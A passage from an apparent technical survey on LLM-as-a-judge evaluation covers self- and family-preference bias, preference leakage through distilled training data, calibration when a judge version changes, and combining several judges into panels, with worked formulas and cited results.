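Comparing judges on one candidate works for pairwise verdicts because every judge hands out the same total. With pointwise scores, a lenient judge would appear to favour everyone. The remedy is to subtract the same comparison for an unrelated candidate. If judge j is related to candidate c, and judge k and candidate d are related to neither, then

excess favour = [S(j, c) − S(k, c)] − [S(j, d) − S(k, d)]

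where S is the average score. Any difference in severity between the judges cancels.

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, tested for family preference and found none. Their benchmark asks a model to read an academic paper and draw a graph of the causes and effects it describes. DeepSeek v3.2 judges the graphs, and DeepSeek R1 is one of the candidates. The gap between DeepSeek v3.2's scores and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.128 for graphs by R1, 0.114 for those by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 for those by QwQ 32B, a Qwen model.

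The excess for R1 is therefore between 0.006 and 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its direction is unclear because the paper's tables conflict on which judge is more lenient. The judge's own preferences have little influence on this task, since it checks each graph against a reference graph and the source text. The result is reassuring for this judge and task, but the researchers tested only one related pair. R1 is only 0.009 behind the model ranked above it in the benchmark, so even a bias this small could affect their order.

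In Han and Kim's study of nine Chatbot Arena models, the newer judges did not consistently favour models from their own developer. Based on the figures given in an earlier section, Google's models did 11 points better with Google's judge than with the other four on average. OpenAI's did 12 points worse with OpenAI's judge, and Anthropic's did 5 points worse with the three Claude judges than with the other two.

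Much of this depends on one judge, GPT-6 Luna, which favoured Anthropic's models by 25 points. When Luna is excluded, Anthropic's models do 13 points better with Claude judges, and Google's advantage with its own judge shrinks to 6 points. In a small panel, one unusual judge in the comparison group can create or hide an apparent family preference, so the test needs several unrelated judges.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) looked for favouritism within a much broader group, models that generate text the same way. Most language models are autoregressive, writing one token after another, while diffusion models fill in many positions at once. Three judges of each type scored one another's answers to 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers adapted the regression from *Play Favorites*, replacing human scores with the average score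 from the other five judges.

Self-preference averaged +0.38 points, but there was no general preference for a judge's own type of model (−0.07, just short of statistical significance). Two judges scored their own type lower, DiffusionGemma by 0.46 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.21. Type differs from family, so this does not contradict the results for families, but it does show that technical similarity need not produce favour. The method is useful when there are no human labels, though it cannot detect a preference that all the judges share.

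### Similar errors and shared parts

A judge can also favour a model from another company because the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity on multiple-choice questions. They calculate how often two models agree, including on wrong options, and correct for the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce, using the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

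Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. The full measure applies the same logic to the probability each model gives to every option.

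Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because strong judges resemble strong candidates. After the researchers controlled for the candidates' accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

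A judge that favours related models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. One possible reason, as with self-preference, is that judges approve answers containing mistakes they would also make. An evaluator can estimate this risk from existing benchmark results that include each model's answers to individual questions.

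Models from different developers may also share parts. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that handle both images and text. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all the models' captions, with and without human-written reference captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They put every judge's scores on a common scale, then compared how the judges scored each model's captions.

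Four of the models contain a Qwen language model, though not all were developed by Alibaba, which makes Qwen. These four tended to favour one another, with above-average scores in 9 of the 12 pairings of judge and judged model. Chance alone would produce about 6, so this result is only suggestive. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, also favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training data. When it judged without reference captions, it scored them 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than the average judge did.

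GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they have no publicly known link. Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause because the companies do not disclose enough about their models. The scores also need careful interpretation because they are divided by the spread among judges, so they depend on which judges are included. Removing one judge that gave Qwen2.5-VL extreme scores raised Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference score from 0.49 to 0.93, even though its own verdicts had not changed.

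A judge that seems to favour a model family may instead favour particular traits in its answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit for identifying these traits. A language model labels which of two answers shows more of a trait, such as formality. The toolkit then measures how strongly the trait is associated with a judge's choices and with a particular model's answers. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait.

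On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's preference for more formal language had a strength of 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 in four sets of human choices. Its preference for more structured formatting was 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 in the human choices. A judge with these preferences will give higher scores to any model that writes formally and uses many headings, including its relatives if they write that way. A family's average can hide such effects, because one trait may raise its models' scores while another lowers them. Broad measures of style can miss them too. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the overall similarity of two models' writing did not predict a judge's support, but that measure does not isolate features such as lists or formatting.

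### How training data carries a judge's preferences

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preference Leakage* how a candidate can pick up a judge's preferences without sharing the judge's developer, parts or mistakes. A developer uses a strong model to write training answers, and a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate their style as well as their content. If the strong model or one of its relatives later acts as the judge, it scores the student's answers too highly because they match its own preferences.

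To test this, the researchers gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Gemini's. The two students then competed on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, first with GPT-4o as the judge and then with Gemini. These were the results on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | Student of GPT-4o wins | Student of Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|
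| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge ranked its own student first. The researchers summarise such results in a preference leakage score. For each student, they calculate how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges, as a percentage of that average. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, so its excess is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%. The excess for Gemini's student is 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. In a close contest without ties, the score roughly equals the change in win rate, in percentage points, when the judge is swapped, which is 18.3 here.

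Both judges evaluate the same answers, so the students' quality cannot explain the swing. However, the score does not show which judge is biased or how much of the swing comes from a general difference in the judges' preferences. The researchers also kept the same two students and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Link between the judge and the source of the training answers | Average score |
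|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

Preference leakage therefore persists through an extra generation of training, but weakens when a related model replaces the original as judge. The figure for the older versions may be low partly because they are weaker judges, and noisier verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%.

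Some pairs of teachers showed no leakage. The scores for two student models were −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and −3.5% and 0.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama. The effect was clear for GPT-4o and Claude, and for every pair that included Gemini. A shared source of training data is therefore a reason to test for leakage, but it doesn't prove that leakage occurred.

Style seems to be an important reason why judges favour their students' answers. The judges could not reliably recognise those answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer in 82.4% of cases. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had a similar effect.

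### Alignment methods with different data sources

Preference leakage can distort a comparison of alignment methods when their training data come from different models. Suppose one researcher trains a model with DPO on labels from GPT-4o, and another trains the same model with SimPO on labels from Gemini. If GPT-4o is the judge, a win for DPO may partly reflect GPT-4o's bias towards a model trained on its own labels.

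Li, Sun and colleagues found a lower score for DPO (5.2%) than for direct imitation of the teacher's answers (23.6%). Even 5.2% is enough to turn a 52% to 48% win into a defeat when the judge changes. The comparison also doesn't show that DPO itself protects against leakage, because the teachers only chose between two sampled answers in the DPO experiment, whereas they wrote the answers in the imitation experiment. DPO might pass on more of the style of the judge's family if models from that family wrote the preferred answers.

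Using the same data for both methods removes most of this problem, but one method may still transfer more of the teacher's style, and the judge would then reward it for that. Mixing in other data reduces the problem only in proportion to the amount added, since the score rose with the share of training answers that came from the teacher, and there was no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

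### Choosing a judge when every strong one has relatives

The strongest judges come from the companies whose models people most want to compare, and many open models were trained on those companies' outputs, so a judge with no link to any candidate may not exist. But usually only a few candidates are close enough in score for family preference to change the conclusion. An evaluator can list each judge's known links to those candidates by developer, underlying model and source of training data, then pick a judge that has no link to any of them or the same link to all.

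When two leading candidates each have a related judge, it is best to run both judges. If candidate A wins under the judge related to B, the result is stronger evidence for A than a win under a neutral judge, because any favour for B would have reduced A's lead. This assumes that the judge favours related models. Some judges mark them down instead, so the evaluator should check this on other candidates.

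If each candidate wins when its own relative is the judge, the comparison does not show which is better. Averaging the two judges' results cancels family preference only if both judges favour their relatives equally. If one judge adds 6 points to its relative's win rate and the other adds 2, the average still gives the first judge's relative 2 points too many.

An unrelated judge can be a worse choice than a related one. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the Gemma judge picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Using it to avoid a preference of about 5 points between two other families would lose most of the information in the verdicts.

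Having a second model from the judge's own family check its judgments is a limited safeguard. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this kind of checking on questions that contain a misleading cue. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, adding a second Qwen model raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was a better checker than the second Qwen model for three of the four kinds of cue tested, although the best outside model depended on the cue.

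Asking the judge to be impartial is not enough to remove its bias. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs of answers, in which some answers came from models trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often the judge erred in favour of the related model than against it. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.3 after a warning about bias and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 7.3 only when the researchers estimated the bias on a separate set of similar examples and corrected the verdicts for it.

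## Comparing scores across judges and judge versions

A judge that favours no model can still change a comparison if it uses the scale differently from another judge. Suppose one judge scores most answers between 7 and 9, and another spreads the same answers between 3 and 9. An 8 is then a typical score from the first judge but a high one from the second.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found a 219-point spread in severity among twelve judges on essays graded out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human grades, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges' grades correlated similarly with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with the human grades, so correlation cannot reveal a difference in severity.

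Judges also differ in how far apart they place good and bad work. On two of four sets of English essays in the same study, all 11 judges were harsher relative to human raters on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a judge's scores would therefore not bring them in line with human scores on every task.

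Many judges use only the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that a preference dataset marked as worse. On a five-point scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored the better answer strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, partly because it often gave both answers the same score. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, of the several scales it compared, judges agreed best with people on the one from 0 to 5.

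### How the widest scale dominates an average

Differences in spread matter most when someone averages several judges' raw scores. In a hypothetical example, two judges rank model A first and model C last, while a third ranks C first and A last.

| | A | B | C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Judge 2 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.16 |
| Judge 3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.63 |
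| Average of raw scores | 6.83 | 7.37 | 7.90 | |
| Average of standardised scores | +0.41 | 0.00 | −0.41 | |

The raw average puts C first, though two of the three judges do not. Judge 3's scores vary ten times as much as the others', so they determine the result. Subtracting each judge's mean to correct for severity would not help, because it leaves the spreads unchanged. The last row also divides by each judge's standard deviation, which gives the three judges equal influence and puts A first.

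If a judge gives nearly every candidate the same score, standardising divides by a tiny standard deviation and turns random differences into large ones. Before standardising, an evaluator should check that each judge's scores distinguish the candidates.

### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate these problems with a simple model of a judge's score:

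score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

The z terms are the judge's assessments of an answer on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and the w terms are the judge's weights on them. The offset b raises or lowers the weighted sum, and g is an increasing function that converts the result into a grade.

| What changes | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The offset b (origin) | All scores shift, but the order stays the same | Calibrate |
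| The weights w (order) | Some pairs change places | Score everything again |
| The function g becomes nearly flat (resolution) | Most answers get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

Calibration means converting one judge's scores to another judge's scale. The simplest useful version matches the two judges' means and standard deviations on the same answers:

converted score = new mean + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old mean)

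If the old judge's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new judge's have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1, an old score of 8.5 is one standard deviation above the mean and becomes 6.5 + 1 = 7.5. This conversion puts old scores on the new scale but always keeps the old judge's ranking.

Calibration cannot correct for a change in how a judge weights its criteria. Suppose answer P scores 8 for soundness and 6 for novelty, while answer Q scores 6 and 8. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 7. A new judge that puts 70% of the weight on soundness gives P 7.4 and Q 6.6. Any formula that converts old overall scores to new ones would give P and Q the same score, so the new judge has to score the answers itself.

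Each model's score is an average over many answers, so swapping the judge can change the model ranking even when both judges put every pair of answers in the same order. Suppose model A's two answers score 6 and 6, and model B's score 3 and 8, so A leads by 6 to 5.5. A new judge turns every 3 into a 4, leaves 6 alone and turns every 8 into a 9. The order of the answers is the same, but B now leads by 6.5 to 6. This kind of reversal can't happen if the old and new scores are related by a straight line.

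### Replacing Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges

Zhang and Yang tested what happens when a newer version replaces a judge from the same family. They used 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, with human reviewers' soundness scores and verified flaws. Of these, 48 were anchors, fixed items that both versions score so their scales can be compared. The anchors were 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. Zhang and Yang preregistered the tests and fixed the exact weights of each open model.

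The table gives results for the wider pool of proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Replacement | Average shift | Tau between versions | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

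The results contradict the common expectation that newer judges are harsher. In two later tests on commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than the smaller one.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and the gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a score. Changing the temperature made no real difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

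The 59% turnover is much weaker evidence of failure than the 93% concentration. Two random selections of 30% would differ in 70% of their members, so 59% is not far from chance, but when most scores are identical, the tie-breaking rule largely decides which proposals make the top 30%. Other figures in the paper imply a turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, possibly because of different tie-breaking. The old Mistral was also a noisy judge. When it scored the same proposals twice, 38% of its top 30% changed.

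Gemma's scores shifted little on average between versions, but their order changed substantially. Compared with the old version, the new one was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. Every calibration formula fitted on 40 anchors predicted the new scores worse than the unadjusted old scores did. The new Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A change in order can therefore be an improvement, though it still makes the old and new scores incompatible.

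The researchers also checked whether the judge versions differed only because one had more information about the proposals' subjects. Giving both versions the same factual notes barely narrowed the gap, and irrelevant notes in the same format narrowed it at least as much.

### Whether Qwen changed only its origin

Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen replacement as mainly an origin change, which would call for calibration. A tau of 0.61 seems low for that, since a pure origin change would give a tau of 1 without noise. But each version's scores also varied when the researchers repeated the scoring, with a tau between runs of 0.70 for the old Qwen and 0.68 for the new one.

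Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all. Under the researchers' own rule, the order has changed if the tau between versions is lower than each version's tau with itself. That is true here, so Qwen needs rescoring under that rule.

By a rough estimate that assumes normally distributed scores and ignores ties, about 12% of pairs truly changed order between versions for Qwen and 22% for Gemma. With normal scores, a tau of τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(πτ/2). Dividing the correlation between versions by the geometric mean of each version's correlation with itself removes the noise, and converting back gives a tau of about 0.76 for Qwen and 0.56 for Gemma. The Qwen versions differ in both the origin of their scale and the order of their scores. Calibration may be enough to keep an average on the old scale, but ranking requires new scores.

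The same problem affects the GPT pair, for which Zhang and Yang also prescribed calibration. On the anchors, the tau between the two versions was 0.85, while each version's tau with itself was 0.89 or 0.92. In this test they checked only for lost resolution and for changed decisions at a pass mark. Calibration did help with pass marks, where the two versions' decisions differed on 19% of proposals, down from 33%.

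The study ranked single proposals, so applying its results to model rankings is an inference. Averaging over hundreds of prompts could raise the tau between model rankings well above 0.61, but a new set of weights would still reorder models that differ consistently on the criteria.

The effect of replacing a judge also depends on the task. When the same judges assessed 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the new Mistral was more lenient than the old one but distinguished correct code from buggy code almost as well. Qwen showed no clear shift. A replacement judge that passes a test on one benchmark therefore needs another test before it is used on a different one.

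### Newer and larger judges are not reliably better

An evaluator might accept new scores that can't be compared with earlier ones if the new judge were sure to be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether larger or newer judges are more accurate by comparing the verdicts of four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, with human labels on four datasets.

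Of 18 comparisons between adjacent Qwen3 sizes or consecutive MiniMax releases, only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the 4-billion version. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it on any dataset.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately misleading pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
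| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The two declines could be due to chance, especially on Judge's Verdict, which had only 200 items. Even so, a judge nearly 19 times as large gave no visible benefit on those datasets. Larger judges had less position bias on LLMBar, however. The smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, while MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7%.

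The study measured accuracy on items and did not rank models, so even judges with equal accuracy here might produce different rankings.

In the essay study, successive updates of one model shifted grades in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Agreement with the human grades rose with the first update and fell with the second. A newer version is a reason to test a judge, since the version number can't be used to predict whether grades will rise or fall or whether the judge will be better.

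### Why pass-or-fail scores are easier to rank

Calibration needs some answers whose scores on the target scale are known. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when an imperfect judge's scores are enough to recover the true ranking without such answers. They assumed an unlimited number of prompts so they could ignore noise.

With two grades, pass and fail, one judge can be enough. Let q be the share of a candidate's answers that deserve to pass, t the chance that the judge passes a good answer, and f the chance that it passes a bad one. The candidate's observed pass rate is

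pass rate = q·t + (1 − q)·f = f + q(t − f)

Suppose the judge passes good answers at the same rate t for every candidate, and bad answers at the same lower rate f. A candidate with a larger share q of good answers then always gets a higher pass rate, so the judge ranks the candidates correctly even if nobody knows how often it errs. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a candidate with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 60%, and one with 50% gets 55%.

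With three or more grades, the same assumption is no longer enough. Suppose a judge gives two candidates these grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as judged | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.80 |
| B, as judged | 50% | 15% | 35% | 1.85 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, B is better. But suppose it marks half of all answers that deserve a 2 down to a 1, whichever candidate wrote them. The true grades are then as follows:

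| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true grades | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| B, true grades | 35% | 30% | 35% | 2.00 |

Now A is better. Both explanations fit the judge's grades perfectly, so no amount of additional data from this judge can show which is correct. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any scale with three or more levels, although they don't affect every set of candidates.

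The example also shows that two judges can rank A and B differently even if neither is biased towards a particular candidate. An accurate judge ranks A first, while one that marks down some middling answers ranks B first. With pass-or-fail grades, if two judges apply the same standard and each judge's error rates are the same for every candidate, their rankings must agree apart from noise. If the rankings differ by more than noise can explain, at least one of these assumptions is false.

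The assumption of equal error rates is hard to meet in practice because family preference breaks it. If the judge in the pass-or-fail example passes 45% of the second candidate's bad answers instead of 30%, that candidate's pass rate rises to 62.5% and it overtakes the better one. The researchers' second proof allows judges to treat their own answers differently, but it requires at least two judges and four candidates.

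The result does not mean that evaluators should turn every scale into pass or fail, which would discard differences between acceptable answers and measure only how often a candidate is good enough. On real benchmarks, Vossler and colleagues found that rankings were robust to doubts about the judges on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SummEval, a set of summaries, but not on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

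### Criteria scores and uncertainty hidden by aggregation

Evaluators sometimes try to make judges comparable by giving them the same list of criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges follow such a list. Four judges rated answers to Arena-Hard prompts for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A regression then measured how much of the variation in overall verdicts the five scores explained.

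| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The judges therefore scored differently under the same instructions. The unexplained variation means that a published list of criteria is a poor guide to how some judges score. This variation is not necessarily error, since a judge's scores may reflect something relevant that the five criteria leave out.

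Scores for different criteria were also highly correlated. In one set-up, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a model that scored well for style nearly always scored well for correctness too, and the five scores were closer to one measurement than to five. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but did not change the models' ranking. In the essay study, separate requests roughly halved the excess correlation between criteria for the cheaper judges.

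Feuer and colleagues also criticise how the benchmark converts verdicts into a leaderboard. After the Bradley–Terry step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in rankings. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty by forcing inconsistent verdicts into a single order. Averaging would produce part of the rise anyway, since noise on single prompts largely cancels in a model's total. Their warning still applies to readers who see only the final ranking. A leaderboard can look smooth even when the criteria leave the judge's individual verdicts mostly unexplained, so evaluators should publish the verdicts as well.

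### Replacing the judge in a running benchmark

When an evaluator replaces a judge, the new judge should first score the same stored answers as the old one. If the evaluator generates new answers, a change in scores could come from either the answers or the judge. The judging prompt, the scale and the program that reads the verdicts should also stay the same for this first comparison.

The evaluator then chooses an anchor set from the benchmark's own answers, including clearly good, clearly bad and ordinary ones, and has both judges score it at least twice. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors chosen this way were enough to diagnose judges that still worked properly. With only eight anchors picked at random, they could not compute the gap between good and bad items in 62% of draws. To compare how the judges rank models as well as single answers, the evaluator should include every candidate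 model's answers to the same prompts, which usually takes far more than 24 answers.

Three checks follow, in this order. The thresholds are Zhang and Yang's.

| Check | Warning sign | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge tell answers apart? | Over half its scores are identical, or good and bad answers differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use it with this prompt |
| Has the order changed? | Tau between the judges is below each judge's tau with itself | Rescore all answers, or keep the old judge |
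| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of decisions at the pass mark differ | Calibrate the old scores |

These thresholds are conventions chosen after a look at some of the data, so they are starting points. A small anchor set can also misjudge the size of a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. Results near a threshold need more anchors.

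Pairwise comparison has no scale to calibrate, but the first two checks, for lost resolution and changed order, still work. If the new judge has lost resolution, it declares many more ties. If the order has changed, the two judges pick different winners more often than repeated runs of a single judge do.

When the purpose is to rank models, rescoring every answer with the new judge is often the simplest choice. In the example from the first section, with 20 candidates and 500 prompts, this takes 10,000 pointwise verdicts. The benchmark's maintainers can then publish the old and new rankings side by side and note which leading candidates changed places. Adding new candidates to a table of old scores using the new judge's scores would give those candidates an advantage or a handicap unrelated to their answers.

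Calibration is more useful for tracking an average over time. In the essay study, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have looked like a 133-point decline in students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. The calibrated judges still disagreed with the human grades on individual essays.

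Providers sometimes replace a judge without notice by changing the model behind its name. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests with a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

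Checking for changes repeatedly requires a statistical test designed for repeated checks. Li found that running an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. With a single planned comparison, rescoring 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes in the essay study. The smallest change required about 100 essays.

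The evaluator should run both judges on the anchors while the old one is still available. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before the researchers could use it on the English essays. An evaluator can avoid this risk by using an open model and keeping a copy of the weights.

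## Combining several judges and reading their disagreement

If no single judge is fair to every candidate, an evaluator can combine the verdicts of several. This works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, because adding more judges doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

### Five ways to combine verdicts

The rule for combining judges can decide which model wins. Suppose two judges each give model A a 52% win rate against model B, and a third gives it 30%. A wins if each judge's ranking counts as one vote, because two of the three rank it first. B wins if the win rates are averaged, because A's average is 44.7%. A majority vote on each prompt could favour either model, depending on how often the judges prefer A on the same prompts.

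| Rule | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each item | Judges are usually right and err on different items | Judges err together, or weak judges outvote a strong one |
| Average of standardised scores | Each judge's spread reflects real differences | A judge that barely separates the candidates adds noise at full weight |
| Average of the judges' rankings | Margins don't matter | A near-tie counts as much as a clear lead |
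| Weights learned from human labels | New items resemble the labelled ones | The weights don't suit a new task, or they copy the labellers' errors |
| Ranking model with a reliability for each judge | Judges follow one common order and err independently | Judges with a shared bias get the highest weights |

Weighting judges' votes can matter a great deal when judges differ in accuracy. If judges err independently and choose between two answers, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%, so one judge at 90% should outvote five at 60%. The formula gives too much weight to judges that repeat one another's errors.

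### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued for panels of judges at a time when most evaluators relied on GPT-4 alone. Its panel had three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows each judge's kappa with human labels on three question-answering datasets, and the tau between its ranking of models on Arena-Hard prompts and Chatbot Arena's ranking.

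| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Tau with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in all four columns and narrowly beat its own best member in three of them. The paper lists nine models, so a tau of 0.778 means four reversed pairs and 0.722 means five.

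GPT-4's poor performance was partly due to the prompt. Its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink. When judging models, it also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, two places above that version's position on Chatbot Arena.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

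On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ²/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

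More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here, and five judges already give 1.95.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing between two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

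Hard items explain only a little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones.

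### Why both papers can be right

Kohli reconciles the two results by noting that a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel scored 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 above the best judge.

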